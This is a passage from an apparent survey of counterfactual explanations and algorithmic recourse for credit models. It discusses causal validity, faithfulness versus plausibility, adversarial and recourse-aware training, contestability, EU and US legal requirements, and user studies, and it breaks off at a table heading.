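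The researchers also tested the advice on other models they had fitted to the same data, with about the same accuracy. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice, but they accepted people who had followed the new method's advice at nearly the same rate as the original model did. The improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, since earning a degree is harder than making a few extra commits. All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available.

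They also assume accurate estimates of the outcome's probability, but a classifier can misjudge the effect of a change even when the feature is a real cause. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with incomes close to £31,250 but rejects those slightly above or below. Raising an applicant's income from £30,000 to £31,250 would lead to approval but hardly affect the chance of repayment, even though income is a cause of repayment.

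Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, add a check for this kind of error. In their loan example, a generator proposes changes to a refused application, using a list of actions possible in the real world, a cost in money and a goal, such as an 80% chance of repayment. A verifier then keeps the proposals that shift the true probability of repayment and rejects those that act like adversarial examples. The paper includes theoretical results on PAC learnability, which concerns whether a model can learn a task to a chosen accuracy, with high probability, from a limited number of examples.

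Using a verifier still requires causal knowledge. Friedbaum and colleagues give the example of an applicant who rents a P.O. box in a wealthy neighbourhood because the lender's model scores addresses there more highly. People with such addresses may repay more often, so a verifier trained only on past borrowers could accept the change, even though renting the box does not make the applicant more likely to repay.

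### What the lender and the applicant lose

Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, each with a 40% chance of repaying, and tells them all to rent the P.O. box. Once they do, its model gives each a 60% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them. It earns £1,000 from every loan that is repaid and loses £1,000 on every default. It expects 60 people to repay, which would earn it a profit of £20,000, but only 40 do, and it loses £20,000.

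The 60 who default have debts they cannot pay and a worse credit record. Anyone who applies after the lender has retrained its model gets no benefit from the P.O. box they paid for. If the lender had recommended actions that raised the real chance of repayment to 95%, it could have expected to earn £90,000 from 100 loans. The applicants would have had to do more to get the loans, and some might have been unable to.

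A lender could instead remove the address from its model or give it less weight. König and colleagues note that this can make predictions less accurate, because features that are easy to manipulate often predict well until people manipulate them. They prefer to keep the model as it is and change the advice.

### When the refusal itself was wrong

Forty of the 100 applicants would have repaid without changing anything, so advising them to earn another £23,333 means asking them to make up for the lender's mistake. The P.O. box leads to a correct approval for these applicants, as declaring extra pets could in Freiesleben's example.

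In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. An applicant who contests a loan refusal needs enough information to demand that the lender revoke it. Whether she could become a better borrower is irrelevant to that demand. König and colleagues also separate the two aims. They suggest supplementing the advice on how to improve with other explanations for people who want to contest a decision.

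The reply is strongest when the applicant can point to an error, such as a loan on her file that she has already paid off, or to a feature that should not count. It is weaker when she argues only that she would have repaid. If an accurate model gives 100 applicants a 40% chance of repaying and the lender refuses them all, about 40 of them would have repaid, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

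Advice on improvement can also hide the error the applicant needs to find. Such advice leaves out every feature that does not cause repayment. If the lender's model penalised her address, the lender would tell her only to earn more or owe less, and she would not learn that her address had counted against her.

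## Training models whose counterfactuals are usable

The suggestion that a 28-year-old should pay late once was absurd, but it correctly reflected the model that Ustun and colleagues had trained. A lender can give the applicant better advice by forbidding such changes or by searching only among realistic applicant profiles, but neither method changes the model.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, conclude that researchers should treat bad counterfactuals as a fault of the model rather than the explanation method. They point out that a method can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. But better training cannot replace rules about which feature values are possible, because any linear score that penalizes late payments will also reward a negative number of them.

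### When faithful and plausible part

Lenders A and B from the earlier example both use income and payments into the account, which nearly always rise together. Lender A weights each at 0.5, while lender B weights income at 1.5 and payments at −0.5. An applicant one standard deviation below average on both would satisfy either lender by raising both to the average. That counterfactual is plausible, but it hides that lender B lowers applicants' scores for money paid into the account. Lender B's nearest counterfactual, which raises income and lowers payments, reveals this but describes an unusual person.

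In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from *p*(*x* | *y*⁺), the true distribution of cases with the desired outcome *y*⁺. They call it faithful if it could have come from *p*_θ(*x* | *y*⁺), the distribution that a model with weights θ has learned for that outcome.

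Validity does not guarantee either property. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small network that recognised over 90% of handwritten digits, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The search method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that the model classifies confidently, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through a generative model, returned a believable 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. The believable image's shape may come from the generative model, so it is weak evidence that the classifier has learned what a 7 looks like.

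### Energy-constrained counterfactuals

Researchers can use an ordinary classifier's scores to construct a distribution of typical cases, which the classifier does not itself provide. They define the energy of an input, *E*(*x* | *y*⁺), as the negative of the model's score for the desired class, and treat the input's probability as proportional to exp(−*E*). An input with a score of 3 is then about 2.7 times as probable as one with a score of 2. To draw samples, they start from random values and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the energy, adding a little noise each time.

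The method of Altmeyer and colleagues, ECCCo, minimises

ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*⁺) + λ₁*d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ₂*E*(*x*′ | *y*⁺) + λ₃Ω(*x*′).

The first two terms are a classification loss and a distance, as in most counterfactual searches. The third favours files that are typical of the desired class according to the model. The last uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to determine which labels cannot be ruled out at a chosen error rate. Ω is larger when neither "approve" nor "refuse" can be ruled out.

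For the linear loan model, the energy is the negative of the score, so the third term rewards ever higher scores. It would push the refused applicant's late payments further below −1.4 rather than back towards zero. The result would be faithful to the model, because nothing in that model makes a negative count less typical. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that the energy term sometimes makes the search overshoot unless they regularise it.

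They compared methods on ordinary ensembles, which average several networks, and on ensembles trained to generate realistic cases as well as classify them. The table shows unfaithfulness, measured as the average distance from samples drawn from the model, and implausibility, measured as the average distance from real cases with the desired outcome. Lower is better for both.

| Data | Ensemble | Method | Distance from model's samples | Distance from real cases |
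|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| California Housing | Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| California Housing | Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| California Housing | Also generative | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| California Housing | Also generative | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| California Housing | Also generative | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
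| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.10 | 0.95 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary | REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.84 | 2.13 |

With the ordinary ensembles, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful but much less plausible than those of the plain search. Altmeyer and colleagues intended this, since they want counterfactuals to be only as plausible as the model permits. With the generative ensemble for California Housing, both faithfulness and plausibility improved. The gains in faithfulness partly result from the design, because the search lowers the energy and the faithfulness measure uses low-energy samples. ECCCo also tends to require larger changes than the plain search.

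ECCCo can show a lender that its model has learned an unrealistic profile of a good borrower. To give applicants better advice without hiding this problem, the lender has to change the model.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence against attacks is to include them in training. For every case *x* with the correct label *y*, adversarial training finds the worst change δ within a radius ε and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss:

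minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

With a linear score and Euclidean distance, the worst change of size up to ε moves the score by ε‖*w*‖, which is 0.71ε for lender A's weights and 1.58ε for lender B's. Both sets of weights give nearly the same decisions for real applicants, so adversarial training favours lender A's, which also give the more plausible nearest counterfactual.

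Researchers first noticed a similar benefit in images. An ordinary classifier's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score, usually looks like noise. A robust classifier's gradient tends to highlight the parts of the image that matter to people, and following it can generate crude images of a class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by comparing how a model responds to changes along the data manifold and to changes off it. They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the model's squared response that comes from off-manifold changes equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

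If the two loan features always matched, the manifold would be the line on which they are equal. Lender A's gradient would lie along that line, while 80% of the squared length of lender B's would be perpendicular to it. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the model must stay sensitive along the manifold to classify real cases. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust models therefore lose most of their sensitivity off the manifold. In their view, an ideal classifier responds only to the part of an image that determines its class, such as a bird and not the branches behind it. They distinguish "weak", "Bayes-aligned" and "excessive" robustness, which differ in their effects on accuracy and on how meaningful the gradients look.

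### Why a smoother model can ask more of an applicant

The distance to a linear model's boundary is the applicant's shortfall divided by ‖*w*‖, which is why the same applicant is further from lender A's boundary than from lender B's. Shrinking the weights forces the applicant to make a larger change only if the weights shrink by a larger factor than her shortfall. If training halves every weight and the shortfall, the boundary does not move.

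Robustness also sets a minimum distance for counterfactuals, because if no change within a radius of ε alters a refusal, every counterfactual must lie further away than ε. Suppose an applicant earns £1,000 less than a lender requires, and the lender then makes its model robust around her file to a radius of 0.2 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of income is £20,000, she now needs a raise of more than £4,000.

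In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how adversarial training affects counterfactuals on the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS datasets. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with perturbation radii from 0 to 0.3, then generated counterfactuals with several methods, including C-CHVAE and the search method of Wachter and colleagues. As the radius increased, the average Euclidean distance between inputs and their counterfactuals rose on all three datasets. The share of valid counterfactuals fell, on average reaching zero for radii above 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider barely changed either result.

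The theory behind these results is weaker than the experiments. For linear models, Krishna and colleagues bound the difference between the weights of ordinary and robust models by

Δ = *N*η(*y*‖*x*‖ + ε√*d*),

where *N* is the number of passes through the data, η is the learning rate and *d* is the number of features. The bound is very loose: even at ε = 0, when the two models are the same, it can be large. They use it to limit how much *more* recourse costs under the ordinary model, which cannot show that recourse costs more under the robust one. The derivation also starts from the formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues later corrected.

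Zero validity does not prove that no counterfactual exists, because a logistic regression with any nonzero weight approves some possible application unless limits on the features prevent it. Krishna and colleagues ran the searches with limited resources and note that the search takes more computation on robust models. They also did not check whether the counterfactuals that disappeared, which required only small changes, would have led to repayment, and some may have been adversarial.

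Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, blame the fixed radius for much of the extra cost. A borrower who is almost creditworthy should be able to win approval with a small change, so a lender should not defend every file against changes of the same size. They tested two alternatives:

- Instance-adaptive training gives each case its own radius, which grows when an attack fails and shrinks when one succeeds.
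- Max-margin training moves the boundary away from correctly classified cases, up to a maximum distance *d*_max. It minimises the sum of max(0, *d*_max − *d*(*x*)) over those cases, where *d*(*x*) is the distance to the boundary, plus a weighted classification loss over the misclassified ones.

On Adult, Give Me Some Credit and the FICO home-equity data, max-margin and instance-adaptive training both gave recourse that required smaller changes than training with a fixed radius. Max-margin training required changes of almost the same size as ordinary models did, and it largely preserved accuracy. Instance-adaptive training reduced accuracy about as much as a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1. With a random search method, the counterfactuals from both were also closer to real approved cases than those from fixed-radius models.

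The drawback was that fixed-radius models resisted attacks better within the radius used in training, although their resistance fell sharply beyond it. Hardy and colleagues had no way to tell which of the remaining small changes were attacks and which would make someone a better borrower.

### Rewarding the existence of recourse

A lender can also train its model so that more of the people it refuses have recourse. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, a paper from the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in effect reverse adversarial training. They minimise the average of

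ℓ(*g*(*x*), *y*) + λ min ℓ(*g*(*x* + δ), 1), where δ is a permitted change.

Here *g* is the model's score and 1 means approval. Training finds the permitted change that brings the applicant closest to approval, then teaches the model to approve the result. Adversarial training instead uses the change that most damages a correct prediction. At each step, the method approximates the loss as linear, so it can find the change by solving a simple optimisation problem.

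The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of bail records. People could change only one or two features, by at most 0.75 standard deviations. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained using λ = 0.8. "Recourse" is the share of refused people for whom a gradient search found a permitted change that reversed the decision.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, recourse-aware | Recourse, ordinary | Recourse, recourse-aware |
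|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 10.2 percentage points, although Ross and colleagues say that the method does not sacrifice performance. On COMPAS, the published rates imply that the share of people given a favourable prediction rose from 72% to about 98%, so the 100% recourse rate applies only to the remaining 2% or so. On Adult, the share of favourable predictions barely changed, so the rise in recourse is more informative.

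The method can also choose the approval threshold to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of people will either be approved or have recourse, provided that future applicants resemble past ones. A lender could meet this guarantee by approving everyone, so it is useful only if the model stays accurate. On the Adult dataset, the guarantee reduced the F1 score, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of deserving people who are approved, from 0.64 to 0.53. An ordinary model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.40 under the same guarantee.

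It is harder to tell whether the newly approved people would repay. The second term of the loss treats everyone, including people who defaulted, as a good borrower after the best permitted change. If that change is a £15,000 raise, the lender trains its model to approve people after the raise without any evidence that the raise would make them repay.

Ross and colleagues checked whether the altered files looked real by training classifiers to tell them from the original files. The classifiers were right only 47% to 56% of the time. However, a file will often still look ordinary after one or two features change by less than a standard deviation, whatever model the lender uses. Ross and colleagues also found that more people in the German data had recourse consistent with an assumed causal model, but they tested only whether people would be approved, not whether they would repay.

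Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this training makes a model fragile to changes in the features people can act on. In their example, an applicant saves the amount the bank asked for, but her working hours fall slightly in the meantime, so the model still refuses her. Under common assumptions, they prove that an arbitrarily small difference in the applicant's features can always make the recourse that takes the least effort fail. They propose training the model to rely more on actionable features and to keep its score close to linear around each case, which makes recourse with a safety margin easier to find.

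Ross and colleagues made small random changes to the actionable features in the Adult dataset, and 92.6% of their model's predictions stayed the same, compared with 97.6% of the ordinary model's. Their model was also less stable on German Credit, by a similar margin, but slightly more stable on the other two datasets. Random changes are a mild test, though, because some combinations of changes can do more harm than a typical one.

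### Training on counterfactuals

Counterfactual training combines the energy idea with adversarial training. The loss that Altmeyer and colleagues minimise has four parts:

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ_div[*E*(*x*⁺) − *E*(*x*′)] + λ_adv ℓ(*f*(*x*_adv), *y*) + λ_reg[*E*(*x*⁺)² + *E*(*x*′)²].

In each round, the method proceeds as follows.

1. Choose some training cases and a different target class for each, then search for counterfactuals under the current model.
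2. Keep a file from early in each search, before any feature has changed by more than ε. This is *x*_adv, and it keeps its original label.
3. Pair each finished counterfactual *x*′ with a real case *x*⁺ from the target class.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the energy of the real case and raise that of the counterfactual. The last term stops the energies from becoming extreme.

With a linear score, the second part of the loss changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the real case and the counterfactual. If a real approved borrower has no late payments and the counterfactual has −1.4, the weight on late payments moves from −0.7 towards zero. A negative count then raises the score by less.

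To protect an immutable feature such as age, the method sets the feature's value in the real case to that in the counterfactual. Differences in age then have no effect on the second part of the loss, so the model has to learn what is realistic from the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature, if the features are independent and normally distributed within each class with the same variances.

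They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table shows the results for the four real tabular datasets. Costs and distances are averages over valid counterfactuals only.

| Data | Distance from real cases | Cost, all features free | Cost, age fixed | Valid, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 70% |
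| California Housing | −11% | +33% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −27% | +18% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | +22% | −66% | 100% → 97% |

A second measure of plausibility, which compares whole groups of files, improved by 25% to 63% on these datasets. Accuracy on unaltered data changed little except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The new models also resisted attacks much better.

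The average size of the required changes is harder to interpret, because when validity falls from 100% to 74%, the average leaves out more than a quarter of the people, perhaps those who would have needed the largest changes. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals, and that a valid counterfactual is of little use if it requires very large changes.

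The results for age do not fit the proposed mechanism well either. On the credit card data, the model's measured sensitivity to age fell to zero, but recourse with age fixed required larger changes. Recourse with age fixed required much smaller changes on Give Me Some Credit, even though sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that other parts of the loss may outweigh the protection, or that their measure of sensitivity may not suit those data.

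Counterfactual training does not ensure that feature values are possible. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a rule for limiting tabular features that allows values at least three standard deviations either side of the mean, so a count of late payments with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 could fall to −5. The method also makes training take longer, although early tests suggest that developers can limit it to the second half of training.

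### Dropping features that nobody can change

The simplest way to change a model is to remove features. Kothari and colleagues observe that lenders' models use features without regard to whether people can act on them, which is how fixed predictions arise. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have defaulted before, and 40 of them would repay a new loan, as would 810 of the other 900. A model that refuses only the 100 with a past default is correct for 870 applicants, or 87%, but none of those refused can ever reverse the decision. If the lender drops the feature and approves everyone, accuracy falls only to 85% and the fixed refusals disappear, but 60 more loans end in default.

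Removing an immutable feature can take recourse away from some people. In the four-feature loan model, an applicant who can close two loans and earn £5,000 more can raise her score by about 0.96. If her score is −0.9, she has a route to approval. Suppose she is 64 and the average age is 40, so her age adds 0.2 to her score. If the lender deletes age and leaves the other weights alone, her score falls to −1.1 and she has no route left. A 28-year-old with a score of −1 and the same options would gain a route to approval.

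A model retrained without a feature may rely more on proxies for it. Without age, for example, a model may give more weight to years in the current job, which a young applicant can increase only by waiting. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that proxies can also defeat counterfactual training, and that a lender could shift its model towards features, such as education, that are harder for disadvantaged people to change.

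A lender may not know which feature to drop, because it is hard to determine what causes a fixed prediction even after finding someone who has one, as Lawless and colleagues note. Ustun and colleagues found that simplifying the models in their audit barely changed the error rate but left some people without recourse, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. They suggest recording only recent defaults, which keeps some of the predictive information and lets a refused applicant become eligible again with time.

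## What applicants, auditors and the law need from a counterfactual

In the loan model with four features, a higher age slightly raises an applicant's score. Consider a 30-year-old who has never paid late and scores −0.05, just below the threshold. The lender would approve her if she earned £2,000 more a year, or if she were 36 and nothing else on her file were different. Acting on the second counterfactual would mean waiting six years, but it is more useful than the first as grounds for a complaint because it shows that the lender treats two people with the same finances differently.

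### Should the search leave age out?

Methods that search only for actionable changes would never return the second counterfactual. Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019) object to this restriction in *FOCUS*, which presents a method that finds counterfactuals for models that combine many decision trees and leaves every feature open to change. They argue that a restricted search makes developers decide in advance what people can change, even though this varies from person to person. It also hides any fixed feature that the model relies on. An applicant cannot change her age, but she can contest its use if she knows that it counted. The researchers would give her a "menu of options" and let her judge which are realistic.

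Researchers who work on recourse answer part of this by pointing out that restricting the search can expose a problem as well as hide one. A search limited to changes the applicant can make can prove that she has no route to approval, as in the audits by Kothari and colleagues. A list of counterfactuals that includes changes to her age doesn't show whether she has one.

Leaving age in the search would not help the 30-year-old much anyway. If the number of loans must be whole and late payments cannot be negative, the search with the L1 distance returns only the £2,000 raise, because the raise is a fifth as large as a six-year change in age when both are measured in standard deviations. The Euclidean search returns a raise of about £1,920 and adds three months to her age. Neither result shows that age alone could have changed the decision. To find that out, someone has to vary her age and keep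 the rest of her file the same.

### Evidence for a complaint

Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to contest a decision with any counterfactual that would have reversed it, not only the nearest. In their example, an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. Even if the extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, Kenji can still rely on the counterfactual about race, since any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute. Huang and Grote require that the feature be one the decision-maker should not use. The model's dependence on it must also be robust enough to justify a review, but need not be enough to overturn the decision by itself.

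The features that matter for a complaint are mostly ones people cannot easily change, but advice can use only features they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot serve both purposes.

Finding the right counterfactual for a discrimination complaint can take many attempts. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two yes-or-no features there are three combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Even if changing the recorded race has no effect, the model may still discriminate by using postcodes that closely track race.

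A counterfactual is sometimes only part of the evidence an applicant needs. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could establish that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it had little bearing on the work.

In other cases a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find the error. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would spot the mistake if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual with a ratio higher than her real one. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

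Auditors, by contrast, want to know how a model treats many people. Suppose a model refuses 20 black applicants it would have approved if their files listed them as white, and 20 white applicants it would have approved if their files listed them as black. The two groups could still have equal approval rates, so an audit that compared only those rates would miss the 40 people with grounds for a complaint. Conversely, Huang and Grote point out that one such counterfactual does not prove discrimination against a whole group.

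An auditor may also learn from results that no applicant could use. In the law-school experiment, for example, the impossible race values were a sign that the model used race.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

A lender that can choose among many true counterfactuals has a reason to choose one that doesn't embarrass it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards actionable explanations invites this kind of abuse. The 30-year-old who is told only about the £2,000 will assume that the lender's decision was sound and that it is up to her to change.

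Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think a lender should give a rejected applicant the explanation that best helps her understand why it refused her. Huang and Grote think this is too narrow for an applicant who wants to complain. Even if race was not the main reason for a refusal, she should be able to contest it if being a different race would have changed the outcome.

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put their own questions to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about race, without receiving true but irrelevant answers about having a PhD. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants also may not know what to ask, so they suggest providing case workers who know the law, the field and the model. Relying on case workers undermines one of the original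 attractions of counterfactual explanations, their low cost.

### What advice takes for granted

Advice has problems even when nobody disputes the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) lists unstated assumptions behind such explanations, and the advice to earn £2,000 more depends on all of them.

- **The change in the file corresponds to an action.** She could get a raise, work longer hours or change jobs, and the rest of her file may depend on which she does.
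- **The training data show how changes compare.** The lender's distance treats £20,000 of income as equal to 12 years of age, however hard either change is for her.
- **The features matter only for this decision.** Longer hours might raise her childcare costs or reduce a state benefit, and the lender's calculation includes neither.
- **The model stays the same, responds in one direction and has only two outcomes.** The lender may have retrained its model by the time she reapplies. If the model's score does not rise steadily with income, a £5,000 raise could fail where £2,000 would have worked. And if the lender also sets interest rates, just reaching the threshold may get her the most expensive loan.

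A lender can deal with the first part of the last assumption by promising to honour its advice until a stated date. The first three require knowledge of the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because a lender that wants to respect her autonomy has to ask about her private circumstances or make assumptions about them.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how this right applies to credit scores. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The information the credit agency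 later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, which the judgment permits but does not require.

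The judgment concerns reasons rather than advice. According to the Court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The judgment does not limit the "variation" to data that the person could change, so the statement about being 36 fits its purpose at least as well as the statement about earning £2,000 more. The words "actually applied" also support using faithful counterfactuals over ones that merely look realistic. For a mistake like the one in Aisha's record, the Court pointed to the separate right in Article 15 to see the data itself. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

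Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the article also applies when a person makes the final decision. It too requires reasons rather than advice that the affected person can act on. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

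Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. The proposed postponement did not include Article 86, but the article depends on that definition.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, known as an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

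US law therefore also requires lenders to give reasons rather than advice, and a lender that gives only advice could break the rule. A lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant can do nothing about it. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

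### How few methods researchers have tested on people

None of these laws settles whether people can use what they receive, and researchers have rarely checked. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and gives two figures for how many had been tested on users, 21% in one place and 25 out of 100 in another. Only seven papers compared one method with another. Most of the rest compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which cannot show whether a realistic counterfactual is better than an unrealistic one.

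Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that nobody had yet seriously benchmarked the formulas used to estimate how much effort a change takes, either by computer or with people. One obstacle, noted in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), is that a realistic test needs participants who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a matter that affects their lives.

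### Understanding

The most direct test of plausibility, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), gave a result that the researchers did not expect. Participants played a 12-round game in which they fed plants to a herd of aliens. A good mixture of the five plants made the herd grow and a bad one made it shrink. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data, which the researchers counted as plausible.

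Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the checks for attention and data quality. The group that saw the closest counterfactuals had larger herds in the last two rounds. The groups did not differ in how useful they found the feedback or how well they could identify the plants that mattered.

This is weak evidence that implausible counterfactuals are harmless, because participants never saw an impossible value comparable to minus 1.4 late payments. The researchers built a full dataset in which every combination of plants appeared equally often, then trained the model on a small sample of it, so a counterfactual missing from the sample was just as realistic as one in it. The experiment suggests that small changes are easier to learn from than large ones.

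People can also feel able to act on an explanation that hasn't helped them. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) measured how capable participants felt of acting on an explanation and then tested them.

| Explanation | Felt able to act | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 |
| Contribution of each feature | 4.46 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual | 4.86 | 1.05 |
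| How the algorithm works | 4.84 | 1.36 |

Counterfactuals improved both measures. A description of the algorithm made people feel just as able to act as counterfactuals did, but led to better test scores. Unlike counterfactuals, it also significantly improved their understanding. Asking people only whether an explanation is helpful would miss these differences.

### Trust and satisfaction

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could carry out the changes) and trust (the belief that the changes would achieve the desired outcome). They report that in an earlier study of lay users, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand,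 Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), satisfaction also depended heavily on whether people felt able to act and whether the explanation matched their sense of fairness.

These results fit the idea that unactionable counterfactuals lower trust, but they don't prove it. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, so participants who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything. Even without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

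### Willingness to act

The evidence on willingness is closer to the lending case. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine being refused a loan and to choose between two ways of getting it. The workers chose the option with the smaller total change about 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The other option was easier according to weights the researchers had set, but many participants disagreed with those weights. One participant preferred moving from a private-sector job to a government job over asking for a smaller loan.

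In a second study, 41 people each made 25 such choices, and the researchers used them to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In a later session, participants preferred the option that fit their own estimates over the nearest one 80% of the time. Many also rejected any change beyond a certain limit. One could not imagine earning over 20% more without changing jobs, and another ruled out a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments.

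A model that first applied these limits and then the personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had designed it using the same data. They had also removed implausible suggestions beforehand, so the study shows that people can find possible changes unacceptable, but it doesn't show how they react to impossible ones. It made no difference whether the suggested income was a round number.

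*GAM Coach* (2023) tested an interactive tool with 41 participants. Most chose plans that felt realistic and within their control. Thirty-three chose a plan generated after they had entered their own preferences, and eight chose a default plan. Participants also liked plans with benefits beyond getting the loan, which contradicts the assumption that features matter only for the loan decision.

Studies conflict on whether distance, the size of the change a plan requires, affects people's willingness to accept it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested 362 people and, according to Choudhury and colleagues, found no correlation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used 14 AI models in place of people to rate 200 plans for 39 refused applicants. All 14 gave lower willingness ratings to plans that required larger changes, but the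 strength of the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. The choice of model could therefore decide the conclusion, and the models would not have to carry out the plans they rated.

People seem to care whether they could carry out a change, and they differ in which changes they could make. Nobody in these studies had to act on the advice, so the results concern what people say they would do.

### One counterfactual for advice and another for challenge

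A lender could give the 30-year-old both counterfactuals, as long as it labels them. Without labels, she might read the one about her age as absurd advice, or the one about her income as the full reason for the refusal.

| | Advice for your next application | Grounds for questioning this decision |
|---|---|---|
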